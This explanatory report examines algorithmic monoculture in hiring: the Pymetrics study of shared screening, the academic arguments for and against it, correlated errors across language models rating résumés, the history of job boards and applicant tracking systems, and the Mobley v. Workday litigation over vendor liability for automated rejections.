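If each application independently had a 41.8% chance of rejection, the chance of ten rejections in a row would be 0.418^10, or about 0.016%, which is roughly one person in 6,000.

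| Positions applied to | People | Rejected by all | Expected if each application were a separate 41.8% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35,712 | 10% (about 3,600 people) | 3.1% (about 1,100 people) |
| 10 | 522 | 4% (about 21 people) | 0.016% (less than one person) |

The result for ten positions looks more dramatic, but it rests on about 21 people. The result for four positions is firmer.

This simple calculation exaggerates how surprising the results are, because some positions reject far more applicants than others. Suppose half the applicants applied only to positions that reject 70% of people, and the other half only to positions that reject 14%. The average rejection rate would still be 42%, but 1.4% of people would be rejected from all ten positions by chance, almost 90 times as many as in the simple calculation.

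Bommasani and colleagues therefore used a stricter baseline. For each person, they took the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied to and calculated how often independent decisions at those rates would all be rejections. In effect, this replaces one person who applied to ten positions with ten randomly chosen applicants, one for each position. The observed share of people rejected everywhere they applied was higher than this baseline for every number of applications, by far more than chance would explain.

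Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company. A person who applied to two companies using the same model would get exactly the same score from both. Few people did this, so most of the extra rejections must come from different models that scored the same stored results similarly.

A shared vendor may not have caused all of these rejections. The baseline treats applicants as interchangeable. If some people are less suited to most of these jobs, separate recruiters would also reject them more often than the baseline predicts. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with the invented-résumé experiment, which sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Rejections there closely matched the baseline, and they take this as a sign that the pattern may be distinctive of centralised screening.

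But that experiment used résumés designed to be equally attractive, so it contained no weak candidates for every company to reject. Bommasani and colleagues also had to treat résumés as one person's if they shared a name and a few other details. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from real differences between applicants. A better test would have several vendors score the same people for the same jobs.

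"Rejected by all" also means rejected for every Pymetrics position a person applied to, and some of those positions may have been at the same employer. About 84% of people applied to only one Pymetrics position, and many of them must also have applied to companies that did not use Pymetrics.

### What if everyone applied everywhere?

Because the models always produce the same result from the same game results, Bommasani and colleagues could test what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and had Pymetrics run their game results through every usable model, which produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, or 11%.

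Nobody applies to 495 jobs across several industries and continents, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They limited each person to models that had also assessed somebody who applied to one of the same positions, an average of 145 models per person. When they drew positions at random from these sets, it took 25 applications before the share of people rejected every time fell below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

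Only 19 of the 3.4 million applicants in the records applied to 20 or more Pymetrics positions, so few come near 25. The average also hides people whom few models recommend. Someone recommended by 11% of models would have about a one in three chance of being rejected by every one of ten models drawn at random, and about a 6% chance if 25 were drawn. Passing a model only puts an applicant in the pile that a recruiter might read.

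### The case against shared screening

One objection to shared screening is that it shuts particular people out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) associate this objection mainly with the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the Pymetrics study, and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Creel and Hellman accept that a single employer may reject people for an odd reason without wronging them. Suppose a model has learned to mark down people who pause before their first move in a game. Slow starters can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but if every employer uses it, they are shut out of a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman think this needs a much stronger justification, even if the people shut out do not belong to any group that discrimination law protects.

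They suggest banning any one company's algorithm from dominating hiring in a sector, and adding some randomness to screening. For example, two equally accurate models may each reject a different good candidate. If employers choose between the models at random for each application, they hire equally good people on average, and neither candidate is certain to be rejected everywhere.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that shared screening may also lead employers as a group to hire worse people. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

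An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates would produce work worth $300, $200 and $100 a day. A recruiter ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise at random. The algorithm ranks them correctly 53% of the time and otherwise at random. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
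| Firm uses its own recruiter | $227.10 | $226.20 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $229.50 | $226.50 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets $226.50, less than the $227.10 it would have got if both had kept their recruiters. When the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed the mistake.

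The loss in this example is 60 cents a day, and it appears only if the algorithm is right between about 52.6% and 54.2% of the time. With a more accurate algorithm, both firms gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that such losses are limited when firms choose freely. A better tool can therefore lead to worse hiring overall, but this is not a strong reason to expect great harm.

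### The reply: the number of jobs stays the same

Raghavan has since become more sceptical about the dangers of shared screening. He and Hedden argue that it does not leave more people without work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Even if all the employers rank applicants the same way, they cannot all hire the top candidate, so the runner-up gets a job at another firm.

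Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that shared screening is more likely to exclude a whole group, such as one race. A single biased algorithm could do so, and 90 algorithms are less likely to all share the bias. But a group can also miss out when no algorithm ranks its members last. If every algorithm ranks someone second behind a different favourite, that person gets no job. They conclude that using one algorithm could raise or lower the risk, depending on what one assumes about the algorithms. A single ranking may also make discrimination easier to find.

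Creel thinks it matters whether a human ever considers an application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is worth little to someone who does not get the job, though they accept that an interview may provide practice or encouragement.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Employers that judge applicants separately learn different things about them, and together they may spot good people whom any one of them would miss. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which each firm's estimate of a candidate contained some error. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate.

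A shared algorithm may also stop employers from discovering good people with unusual backgrounds. Hedden and Raghavan call this objection "perhaps the most compelling". Like Li and colleagues, who studied a single company, they modelled it as a bandit problem, using 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Firms that miss their first choice must hire someone else, which forces some exploration. Even so, firms with separate starting information hired better people over time than firms that shared information.

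In both simulations, the firms did best when a single algorithm pooled everyone's information. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building one may be impractical, because somebody would first have to collect every employer's judgements. Their simulations also assume that a good candidate is equally good for every firm. That assumption did not fit the three Mexican employers whose retention records Alidaee and colleagues studied, where a model trained at one employer did no better than chance at the others. Averaging models like those could make each employer's predictions worse.

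### Testing both sides against the Pymetrics records

The Pymetrics records are compatible with both positions because they don't show what happened after the recommendation. When models agree, the total number of recommendations need not change, but fewer people share them. Among people who applied to four positions, about 10% got no recommendations, compared with the 3% expected by chance, while others got more than expected. The study's figures could therefore all be right even if shared screening left the number of people out of work unchanged.

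Shared screening is most worrying if it excludes the same people for years, because long unemployment damages people's health and makes employers less likely to interview them. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that one algorithm would keep choosing the same people, since its rankings should change as candidates gain experience. Their argument is less convincing for Pymetrics, whose games measure traits that a new job or qualification may not change much. Few people applied often enough for the records to settle the question, and the records contain no employment histories. Linking them to tax or social security data would show whether people with no recommendations took longer to find work.

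The loss of information is plausible here but untested. All the models used the same games, so none could account for a strength the games did not measure. Each model also learned from the employer's current staff. If Pymetrics had already screened some of those staff, the next model would learn partly from people the last one had let through. To find out whether good applicants were lost, an employer would have to hire some people the software did not recommend and see how they did.

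Counting jobs also leaves out pay. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that shared screening could help the applicants it favours, because someone every employer wants can use one offer to bargain over another. By the same reasoning, a person with only one interested employer has little to bargain with, even if they find work.

### Language models from different companies

Buying from different suppliers may not protect employers from these problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs themselves. When one model gave a higher rating than the human did, others tended to do the same. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

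The researchers then simulated employers that all advertised the same job and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer uses the same model, three-quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 employers each choose applicants at random, only 0.3% get none. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got none. Using different models helped a lot but still left out many more people than independent decisions would. Some of those rejections may be justified, because a few résumés may have suited the job badly.

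Kim and colleagues also ran a version closer to Hedden and Raghavan's argument, with 60 applicants and 30 employers that each had one job, so the number of people without work could not change. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better when all employers used one model, because those at the top of the list had more offers to choose from. Employers did worst with a single randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each company, although those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection, so in this test accuracy mattered more to employers than variety.

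Sending many applications also helped less when employers shared a single model. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. Shared screening could weaken the advantage of jobseekers whose agents apply for everything, because the same model judges each application. The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may agree with one another more, since agreement rose with accuracy.

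### Employers that look further down the list

Hedden and Raghavan's claim about a fixed number of jobs assumes that employers fill their vacancies, but they may not if they all pursue the same people. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026) assume that employers share an algorithm and ask whom each should interview.

In the model, the shared score is a person's chance of passing an interview, and someone with several offers picks one at random. Suppose there are 100 applicants with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and two firms that can each interview 20. Anyone who would pass at one firm would also pass at the other.

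- If both firms interview the top 20, about 18 people pass. The firms make 18 hires between them.
- If they divide the top 40 between them, about 32 people pass. The firms make 32 hires.

Each firm can choose the second plan out of self-interest. Interviewing a candidate with a score of 0.6 whom nobody else interviews gives the firm a 60% chance of a hire. Interviewing the best candidate gives it only a 50% chance if the rival interviews them too. Once the firms have spread out, neither gains by going back to its rival's candidates.

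If each firm can interview 35 people, both should interview the strongest candidates, those scoring above about 0.87, and divide those scoring between 0.43 and 0.87. They then make about 41 hires instead of 29. The gain is larger with more firms. When very many firms each interview a tenth of applicants, spreading out their interviews produces five to ten times as many hires, depending on how closely those interviews agree. In the cases that Baek and colleagues calculated, a central planner could have done at most 15% better than firms acting in their own interest.

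A firm's best plan may be to interview the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth but skip the second, where competition is fiercer. This gives some lower-ranked people an interview they would not otherwise have had.

In the model, each firm interviews once and stops. A real employer that loses its first choices usually goes on to others, so crowding may lead more to extra interviews and slower hiring than to unfilled posts. Baek and colleagues also look at firms that keep interviewing until they reach a hiring target, and find that those that avoid one another need far fewer interviews.

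The main practical obstacle is that an employer knows whom it interviewed and who turned it down, but not how many rivals wanted the same person. In a simplified case with two groups of applicants, Baek and colleagues found that a firm might need hundreds of past interviews to work out from its own records which group offered the better chance of a hire. The platform can see every employer's choices, so it could tell the firm.

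With disclosure, an employer would also learn when nobody else wanted an applicant, which could lower that person's pay. Bommasani and colleagues point out that employers are not allowed to agree wages with one another, and worry that reliance on one vendor could weaken competition for staff. Baek and colleagues' model leaves out pay, so it cannot show whether applicants would gain more from the extra interviews than they might lose in bargaining power.

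## Earlier hiring technologies: did the first adopters keep their lead?

A platform with access to every employer's choices keeps that advantage only while employers keep using it. Hiring agents have been on general sale for little more than a year, which is too short to show how long employers will stay. Job boards and applicant tracking systems (ATS) have a longer record, and in both markets the early leaders eventually lost their place to companies that started later.

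### Job boards: from Monster and CareerBuilder to Indeed and LinkedIn

Monster opened as The Monster Board in 1994, and CareerBuilder followed in 1995. By October 2001, Monster accounted for 54.5% of the time people spent on career sites, according to Bernard in the trade publication MediaPost.

Monster's control over hiring was much smaller than its share of the audience. In 2004 it supplied 8.6% of employers' external hires, CareerBuilder 8.1% and Yahoo's HotJobs 6.1%, according to an industry report cited by the trade site RecruitingDaily. More than three-quarters of external hires came from other sources. The trade magazine Workforce reported that HR chiefs often used all three boards, so employers were not tied to one.

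Indeed launched in 2004. It gathered job advertisements from many sites into one search and charged employers for each click. Monster and CareerBuilder let Indeed show their listings, and RecruitingDaily argues that a simple legal letter would have stopped it. Indeed had 8 million visitors in June 2009, up 59% from a year earlier, according to Comscore's *Americans Turn to Career Sites During Economic Downturn* (2009).

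In October 2010, six years after its launch, Indeed drew 12.3 million visitors, just ahead of Monster (12.1 million) and CareerBuilder (11.3 million). MediaPost's *Indeed Takes Top Job Search Spot From Monster* adds that these figures cover only the main sites. With partner sites included, CareerBuilder still had 21.2 million visitors and Monster 14.7 million, so the change of leader was more gradual than the headline suggests.

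LinkedIn took a different part of the market by giving recruiters access to people who were not looking for a job. Many of the 61 HR professionals interviewed around Atlanta and Raleigh filled senior posts through LinkedIn and used job boards for junior ones, according to HR Dive. The boards had been well placed to collect data on jobseekers and employers, but few people saw its value when the boards started, CMSWire notes. Their early start therefore gave them no data advantage.

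Monster was worth $8.4 billion at its peak in 2000. In 2016 the staffing company Randstad agreed to buy it for $429 million, about 5% of its peak value, according to Xconomy's *As Monster Gets Eaten by Dutch Firm Randstad, a Dot-Com Pillar Falls*. The peak came during the dot-com bubble, so the fall in value exaggerates how much business Monster lost. Monster and CareerBuilder merged in September 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in June 2025.

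The owner of CareerBuilder and Monster blamed AI for their bankruptcy, according to Bloomberg Law's *CareerBuilder, Job Website Toppled by AI, Wraps Liquidation* (2025). AI can be only a small part of the explanation, since Indeed had overtaken both sites long before ChatGPT existed. ERE's *CareerBuilder + Monster Initiates Chapter 11, Is Selling Core Businesses* (2025), by a former Monster employee, also blames the sites' slow response to social media, search engines and the market for hourly work.

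Lenders and noteholders who were owed nearly $363 million will share about $33.6 million. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised on the sale, reports that the career-technology company BOLD was to buy the job boards and keep both brand names.

LinkedIn is better protected than Monster was against rivals that reuse its content. Indeed could easily build a service on other sites' listings because employers want their advertisements to appear in as many places as possible. LinkedIn's main asset is its members' profiles, which are closed to outside bots, so a rival agent cannot build on them in the same way unless LinkedIn allows it, a regulator requires it or members also put their profiles elsewhere.

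### Applicant tracking systems: Taleo, Workday and their challengers

Oracle's Taleo was for many years the leading applicant tracking system among large American companies. In 2019 Ongig, which sells software for writing job descriptions, checked the careers pages of the Fortune 500 and found Workday at 22.6% (113 companies) and Taleo at 22.4% (112). Workday's total included one company that was still moving over from Taleo. With its other products included, Oracle was still ahead at 24%.

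Workday then moved well ahead. Jobscan's *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026), which also relies on careers pages, puts Workday's share of the Fortune 500 at 39.2% in 2025 and just over 40% in 2026, while Taleo's share is falling. SAP's SuccessFactors had 14.4% in Ongig's count and 12% in Jobscan's.

Recruiters do not seem to have driven this change. Industry experts told SHRM in 2019 that finance chiefs bought Workday for its financial software and then gave its recruiting module to recruiters, who had no say in the decision. Some recruiters worked in a second system they preferred and copied the data into Workday for reporting. Workday's success supports the idea that a company that already supplies related software can win a new market, even if its product there is neither early nor the best.

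Taleo's decline also shows how slowly large employers switch systems. One analyst told SHRM that many of her Fortune 500 clients had no plans to leave Taleo and were buying extra tools to use alongside it. Employers appear to be adding AI in the same way. Jobscan found chatbots from Paradox, now part of Workday, on the careers pages of companies that use various applicant tracking systems, but only seven Fortune 500 companies managed applications through Paradox alone.

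Large companies from other industries aren't guaranteed success in hiring software either. One of SHRM's experts predicted that Google's new applicant tracking system would soon dominate the market among small employers, but Google closed it in 2020.

Greenhouse had only two Fortune 500 customers in 2019, but Huntr's *2025 Annual Job Search Trends Report* shows that it is strong among other employers. Jobseekers save vacancies in Huntr's tool, and Huntr identifies the ATS from each vacancy's web address. During 2025, Greenhouse rose from about 26% of usage to just over 30%, and Ashby, a newer system, rose from about 6% to more than 10%. Workday fell below 20%, while iCIMS and Lever each lost several points.

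These figures mostly cover American technology and office jobs. Users saved 1.67 million vacancies, and 62% of those with a known location were in the US. Internet software and services companies posted 22% of the vacancies, and 27% were for engineers and developers. The mix of company sizes is more representative, since about half of the vacancies came from companies with more than 250 staff, not far below such companies' share of US employment.

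Huntr's method also misses some systems, because if a company shows its Greenhouse vacancies on its own web address, Huntr counts the company's site instead of Greenhouse. The figures are shares of saved vacancies, not of employers, so Greenhouse's share could rise without new customers if its existing customers advertised more jobs. Even so, a four-point rise for Greenhouse and a near-doubling for Ashby in one year suggest that a newer system can still gain ground quickly among growing employers.

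Which system leads depends on the measure:

| What the source counts | Leader | Workday's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune 500 companies, 2026 (Jobscan) | Workday, about 40% | First |
| 13,130 companies whose vacancies Jobscan's users checked, 2016–2026 | Greenhouse, 19.0% | 17.5% |
| Vacancies saved by Huntr's users, December 2025 | Greenhouse, just over 30% | Under 20% |
| ATS revenue, 2024 (Apps Run The World) | iCIMS, 10.7% | Third |

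*The Rise of Mid-market Recruitment Tech*, a post by the research firm Everest Group, describes a similar split in which older vendors still dominate among large employers, while Greenhouse, Ashby and others are winning growing businesses with software that recruiters find easier to use. Older vendors can respond by buying a challenger, as SAP did with SmartRecruiters. Large employers may then keep the same vendor for decades while using technology it acquired this way.

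### Did employers that invested early in AI grow faster?

The success or failure of a software vendor is weak evidence about the employers that use its software. The most detailed evidence on employers is about AI in general and predates agents. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) compared US listed companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. It measured each firm's AI investment by the share of its staff with AI skills, identified from résumés and job advertisements.

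Firms that invested more in AI grew more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI staff was associated with 19.5% higher sales, 18.1% higher employment and a 22.3% higher market value, but no change in sales per worker. The researchers conclude that AI helped firms develop new products rather than make existing ones more cheaply. The link with growth was much stronger among firms that were already large.

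This comparison has a selection problem, because strong firms adopt new technology first and would probably have grown faster without it. In an invented group of 100 firms where AI has no effect on growth, 50 are well run and grow by 30%, and 50 are badly run and grow by 10%. If 40 of the well-run firms and ten of the badly run firms adopt AI, adopters grow by an average of 26% and non-adopters by 14%. The gap of 12 percentage points looks like an effect of AI, but it exists only because more of the well-run firms adopted it. Comparing well-run firms only with one another would remove the gap, but researchers cannot always tell which firms are well run.

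Babina and colleagues tried to address this in several ways. They found that the firms that invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand, and that sales rose two to three years after the investment. They also used an instrumental variable, something that affects AI investment but should not affect growth in any other way. Their instrument was firms' long-standing recruitment from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. When interest in AI took off after 2012, firms with these ties could hire AI graduates more easily, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. The extra AI investment that came from these ties also predicted growth.

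That makes a real effect more likely, but the explanation for it is less certain. With the instrument, the link between AI and new trademarks or product patents was clear only after the researchers controlled for firms' earlier growth. They found no clear link with changes in the range of products firms sold.

Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. With controls, an increase of one standard deviation in an industry's share of AI staff was associated with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the leading firm's share of sales and of about 120 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, and Babina and colleagues say they are not necessarily causal.

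A bigger share of sales also doesn't necessarily give a firm control of hiring. A payroll administrator can work in almost any industry, so she still has many employers to choose from when one retailer outsells its rivals. A nurse or a car-body designer has less choice. The 18.1% rise in employment may matter more, because early investors had more jobs to fill on their own terms and with their own screening.

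Between 2010 and 2018, firms needed scarce specialists to use AI, which made an early lead hard to copy. Employers can now rent an agent, so an early lead may not last as long. It is still hard to separate the effects of adopting early from the advantages that early adopters already had. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which studies companies' use of ChatGPT, found that the earliest adopters among US listed companies were larger, had higher market valuations and relied more on intangible assets such as software and know-how. It suggests that generative AI could widen the gaps between firms, but does not link use of ChatGPT to companies' later performance.

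There is little evidence of gains since then. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that labour force surveys and official records show modest effects on productivity and employment, smaller than those in experiments. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though large organisations were using agents more widely. Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 6% of respondents were "high performers", whose organisations owed at least 5% of operating profit to AI. Most early adopters therefore do not yet have a large financial lead, although profits may take time to respond, as sales did in the 2010s.

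### Building software instead of buying it

Earlier ATS customers could switch vendors or buy extra tools, but few could write their own software. Ongig counted 13 Fortune 500 companies with in-house systems in 2019, and named Apple and Facebook among the large technology companies that had them. Coding agents, which write and test programs, could make such systems much cheaper to build.

Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. They asked only people whose organisations regularly used AI, so this is about 28% of the whole sample. A company that dropped one minor feature counts the same as one that replaced a major system. The figure also does not show how many of these decisions involved hiring software, or whether the in-house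 versions worked.

There is no sign yet that large companies are abandoning ATS vendors. Jobscan could not detect a vendor's system at 13 Fortune 500 companies in 2026, and suggests that they may have built their own. The number was also 13 in 2023, then fell to eight in 2024 and rose to 11 in 2025. A company could also keep its ATS and build its own tool to rank the applications inside it, which is probably easier, but this would not be visible on its careers page.

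Coding agents therefore threaten the sellers of small add-ons most, while LinkedIn and the large ATS vendors are better protected. A team of engineers could plausibly build a tool that summarises interviews, schedules calls or scores résumés against the company's own criteria, but it could not build a billion candidate profiles. It could write a program to store applications, but it would then have to maintain the program, keep the records secure and connect it to payroll. Vendors can also use coding agents, and a start-up could use them to build a cheaper rival to an established ATS.

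Employers with engineers probably gain the most. Among large organisations, 31% were scaling coding agents, compared with about 20% of all respondents. Nearly half of the high performers had dropped a software purchase, compared with 31% of the others. The share that had dropped one was 41% in technology, 27% in advanced manufacturing and 19% in insurance, though some of these groups are small.

Leading firms are also hiring a growing share of the AI specialists who change jobs, according to *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). Coding agents may reduce the need for specialists, but someone still has to judge whether a screening tool rejects the right people. A local builder or care home is unlikely to have anyone who can do this, and will probably keep using whatever its job platform or applicant tracking system provides.

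Large employers that build their own screening tools could depend less on a vendor's hidden ranking. Their decisions might not become more varied, because many of these tools would run on the same few language models, which tend to make the same mistakes. Public employment services such as Barcelona's might gain more than most from a tool they could inspect. But only 17% of McKinsey's respondents in the public and social sector said their organisation had built something instead of buying it, the lowest rate of any sector.

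## Court cases, audits and laws: who answers for an automated rejection

When an employer builds its own screening tool, no other company shares the blame if the tool rejects the wrong people. Most employers rent one, so the vendor that sells the hiring software and the supplier of the AI model inside it may also have contributed to a rejection. Two American lawsuits test whether applicants can hold the vendor responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, jobseekers accuse Workday of discrimination. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, jobseekers accuse Eightfold of compiling reports on them without the disclosures that consumer law requires. Neither case has reached trial.

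### One rejection, three companies

Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff against Workday, says he applied for a customer service job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected within the hour. The allegation appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so nobody has yet established what happened to the application.

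The speed of the rejection suggests that software rejected him, but it doesn't show whose instructions the software followed. Unum might have set a knockout question in its applicant tracking system, perhaps about shift work. Or it might have switched on Workday's Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the résumé, compares them and labels the applicant "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Who is legally responsible depends on which of these happened, and the applicant cannot see which one did.

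Workday stores any score its software gives an applicant. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin noted that Workday can see which customers have turned on its AI features. With a customer's consent, it can also look up the label that Candidate Skills Match gave a particular applicant. Without that consent, its contracts forbid it to open applicants' personal data unless a court orders it to.

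The plaintiffs asked for that data, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge declined to make Workday produce it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday "controls" the data, because it has no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some of the companies the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday, and the judge encouraged everyone involved to work out a solution together.

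Knowledge of why an applicant got a low score is just as scattered. The employer knows its own filters and how far down the list its recruiters read. The vendor knows how its software reaches a label. If a language model judged the applicant, the model's supplier knows how it trained the model but probably not which job the applicant was being judged for. An AI agent can write out its reasons, as LinkedIn's does when it cites evidence for and against a candidate. Written reasons are easier to understand than a score, but a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its ranking.

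| | Employer | Hiring-software vendor | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the score | Sees it and decides who else may | Stores it, with limited rights to open it | Processes the text behind it; may keep nothing |
| Can explain it | Its own filters and cut-offs | How the software scores | How it trained the model |
| Can be sued in the US for discrimination | Yes | Perhaps, if Mobley's theory survives | Untested |
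| Must check for bias | In New York City, yes | In the EU, from December 2027 | No duty specific to hiring |

### When a vendor is the employer's agent

American laws against job discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday maintains that a software vendor is neither. Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday was either, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case. In his second, more detailed complaint, he said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and every employer had turned him down. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, which is historically Black, so a recruiter or a model could infer his race and age from that line.

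In July 2024 Lin allowed the core of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent. The discrimination statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent, whether it uses people or software, if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview.

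Workday argued that the phrase "any agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do, and that a wider reading would make the separate mention of employment agencies redundant. Lin disagreed, because an employment agency finds workers for an employer, whereas an agent carries out the employer's own functions. She also asked Workday's lawyer to consider a vendor that builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling its customers. The customers would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

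The hypothetical shows a real gap, but a higher court could still disagree with the judge. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has ruled that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. It has not decided whether outside companies can be.

Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, finding too little to support it. The surviving federal claims therefore concern adverse impact, which courts call disparate impact, and do not require proof of intent. She dismissed the theory that Workday is an employment agency as well, because the complaint did not show that the company finds workers for employers.

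That second dismissal may not protect vendors of AI agents. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant searches for people and drafts messages to them, which looks much more like finding workers than like sorting applications. A vendor that has moved from screening applicants to finding candidates could therefore face the kind of claim that was dismissed against Workday. No court has yet ruled on this argument in a case about a recruiting agent.

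The agency theory does not make a vendor such as Workday liable when its software merely applies an employer's own criteria. Lin compared such software to a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort people by age. Unum alone would be responsible for a knockout question it wrote. A vendor's legal exposure therefore grows as its software goes further beyond applying the employer's criteria, and agents go further than any earlier hiring product.

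Vendors therefore have a reason to keep a person formally in charge. After the June 2026 ruling, a Workday spokesperson told HR Dive that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". But Lin held in 2025 that applicants can have a claim even if the software did not automatically reject them, because it can take part in a decision without making it. A "low" label that the recruiter saw could be enough. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she could "almost blindly" advance whomever an agent passes. On Lin's reasoning, a recruiter who did so would not shield the vendor.

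### The collective action on age

Four other people over 40 joined Mobley in asking for a collective action on the age claims. Each person has to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action can bind everyone in the group who doesn't opt out. Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025, which only allowed the plaintiffs to notify others and invite them to join. She did not weigh the evidence, but the plaintiffs had to make substantial allegations that Workday had treated the group in a similar way.

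To belong, a person must have been at least 40 and applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. Three more conditions apply:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application;
2. the result was not a recommendation to hire;
3. the employer received that result, or Workday's software rejected the person automatically.

Lin left the two sides to agree on what counts as a recommendation, for example whether "good" is enough or it must be "strong". In July 2025 she extended the group to people assessed by HiredScore's features, although Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product it had bought later.

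Workday warned that the group could run to hundreds of millions, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. The 1.1 billion figure covers applicants of every age and includes rejections by recruiters and knockout questions. Workday offered it as a reason not to notify anyone, and Lin found that it ignored the limits on membership. Press reports have nonetheless repeated it as the size of the case, which more than 15,000 people have joined. For example, Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, uses it to show how significant the suit is.

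Lin also decided that applicants seeking an order to stop the practice have to show only that the AI denied them the chance to compete on equal terms, even if they would not have got the job. Claims for money may require more. The standard for stopping the practice suits cases about gatekeeping power, because a rejected applicant can hardly ever prove that an employer would otherwise have hired them.

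### The rulings of 2026

The age claims depend on a disputed reading of the law. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects job applicants as well as employees from adverse impact, as HR Dive reported. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta had earlier ruled the other way, but their decisions do not bind courts in California. Workday asked to take the question straight to the Ninth Circuit, and Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the plaintiffs could win at trial and still lose on appeal.

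The ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned California's discrimination law. Workday argued that the law could not protect people outside California who had applied for jobs in other states. Lin allowed the claims because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, runs and controls its tools from its Californian headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin relied on a 2023 decision of California's Supreme Court, which held that an employer's agent is liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is also liable.

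LinkedIn and Eightfold also have their headquarters in California. If the ruling stands, California law could govern much of the country's hiring software. The obvious way for a vendor to avoid it would be to move the work elsewhere.

Lin also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, who has had asthma and cancer, to proceed. Hughes alleges that hiring algorithms can use medical leave or signs of treatment and recovery as stand-ins for illness. Workday replied to the suit that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at age, race or disability. That does not fully answer the allegation, because an employment gap can look like a weak qualification and also reveal an illness.

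Two other claims failed because the plaintiffs had added them without the court's permission. One was an Asian American plaintiff's race claim, and the other was that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants. Lin did not decide whether either claim had merit.

### The motion to decertify

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve class actions, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. On 10 November Workday filed its opposition and a motion to break up the age collective. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises both documents. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 people would have to sue one at a time, which few could afford over a single rejection, but the ruling would not mean that its software is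 fair.

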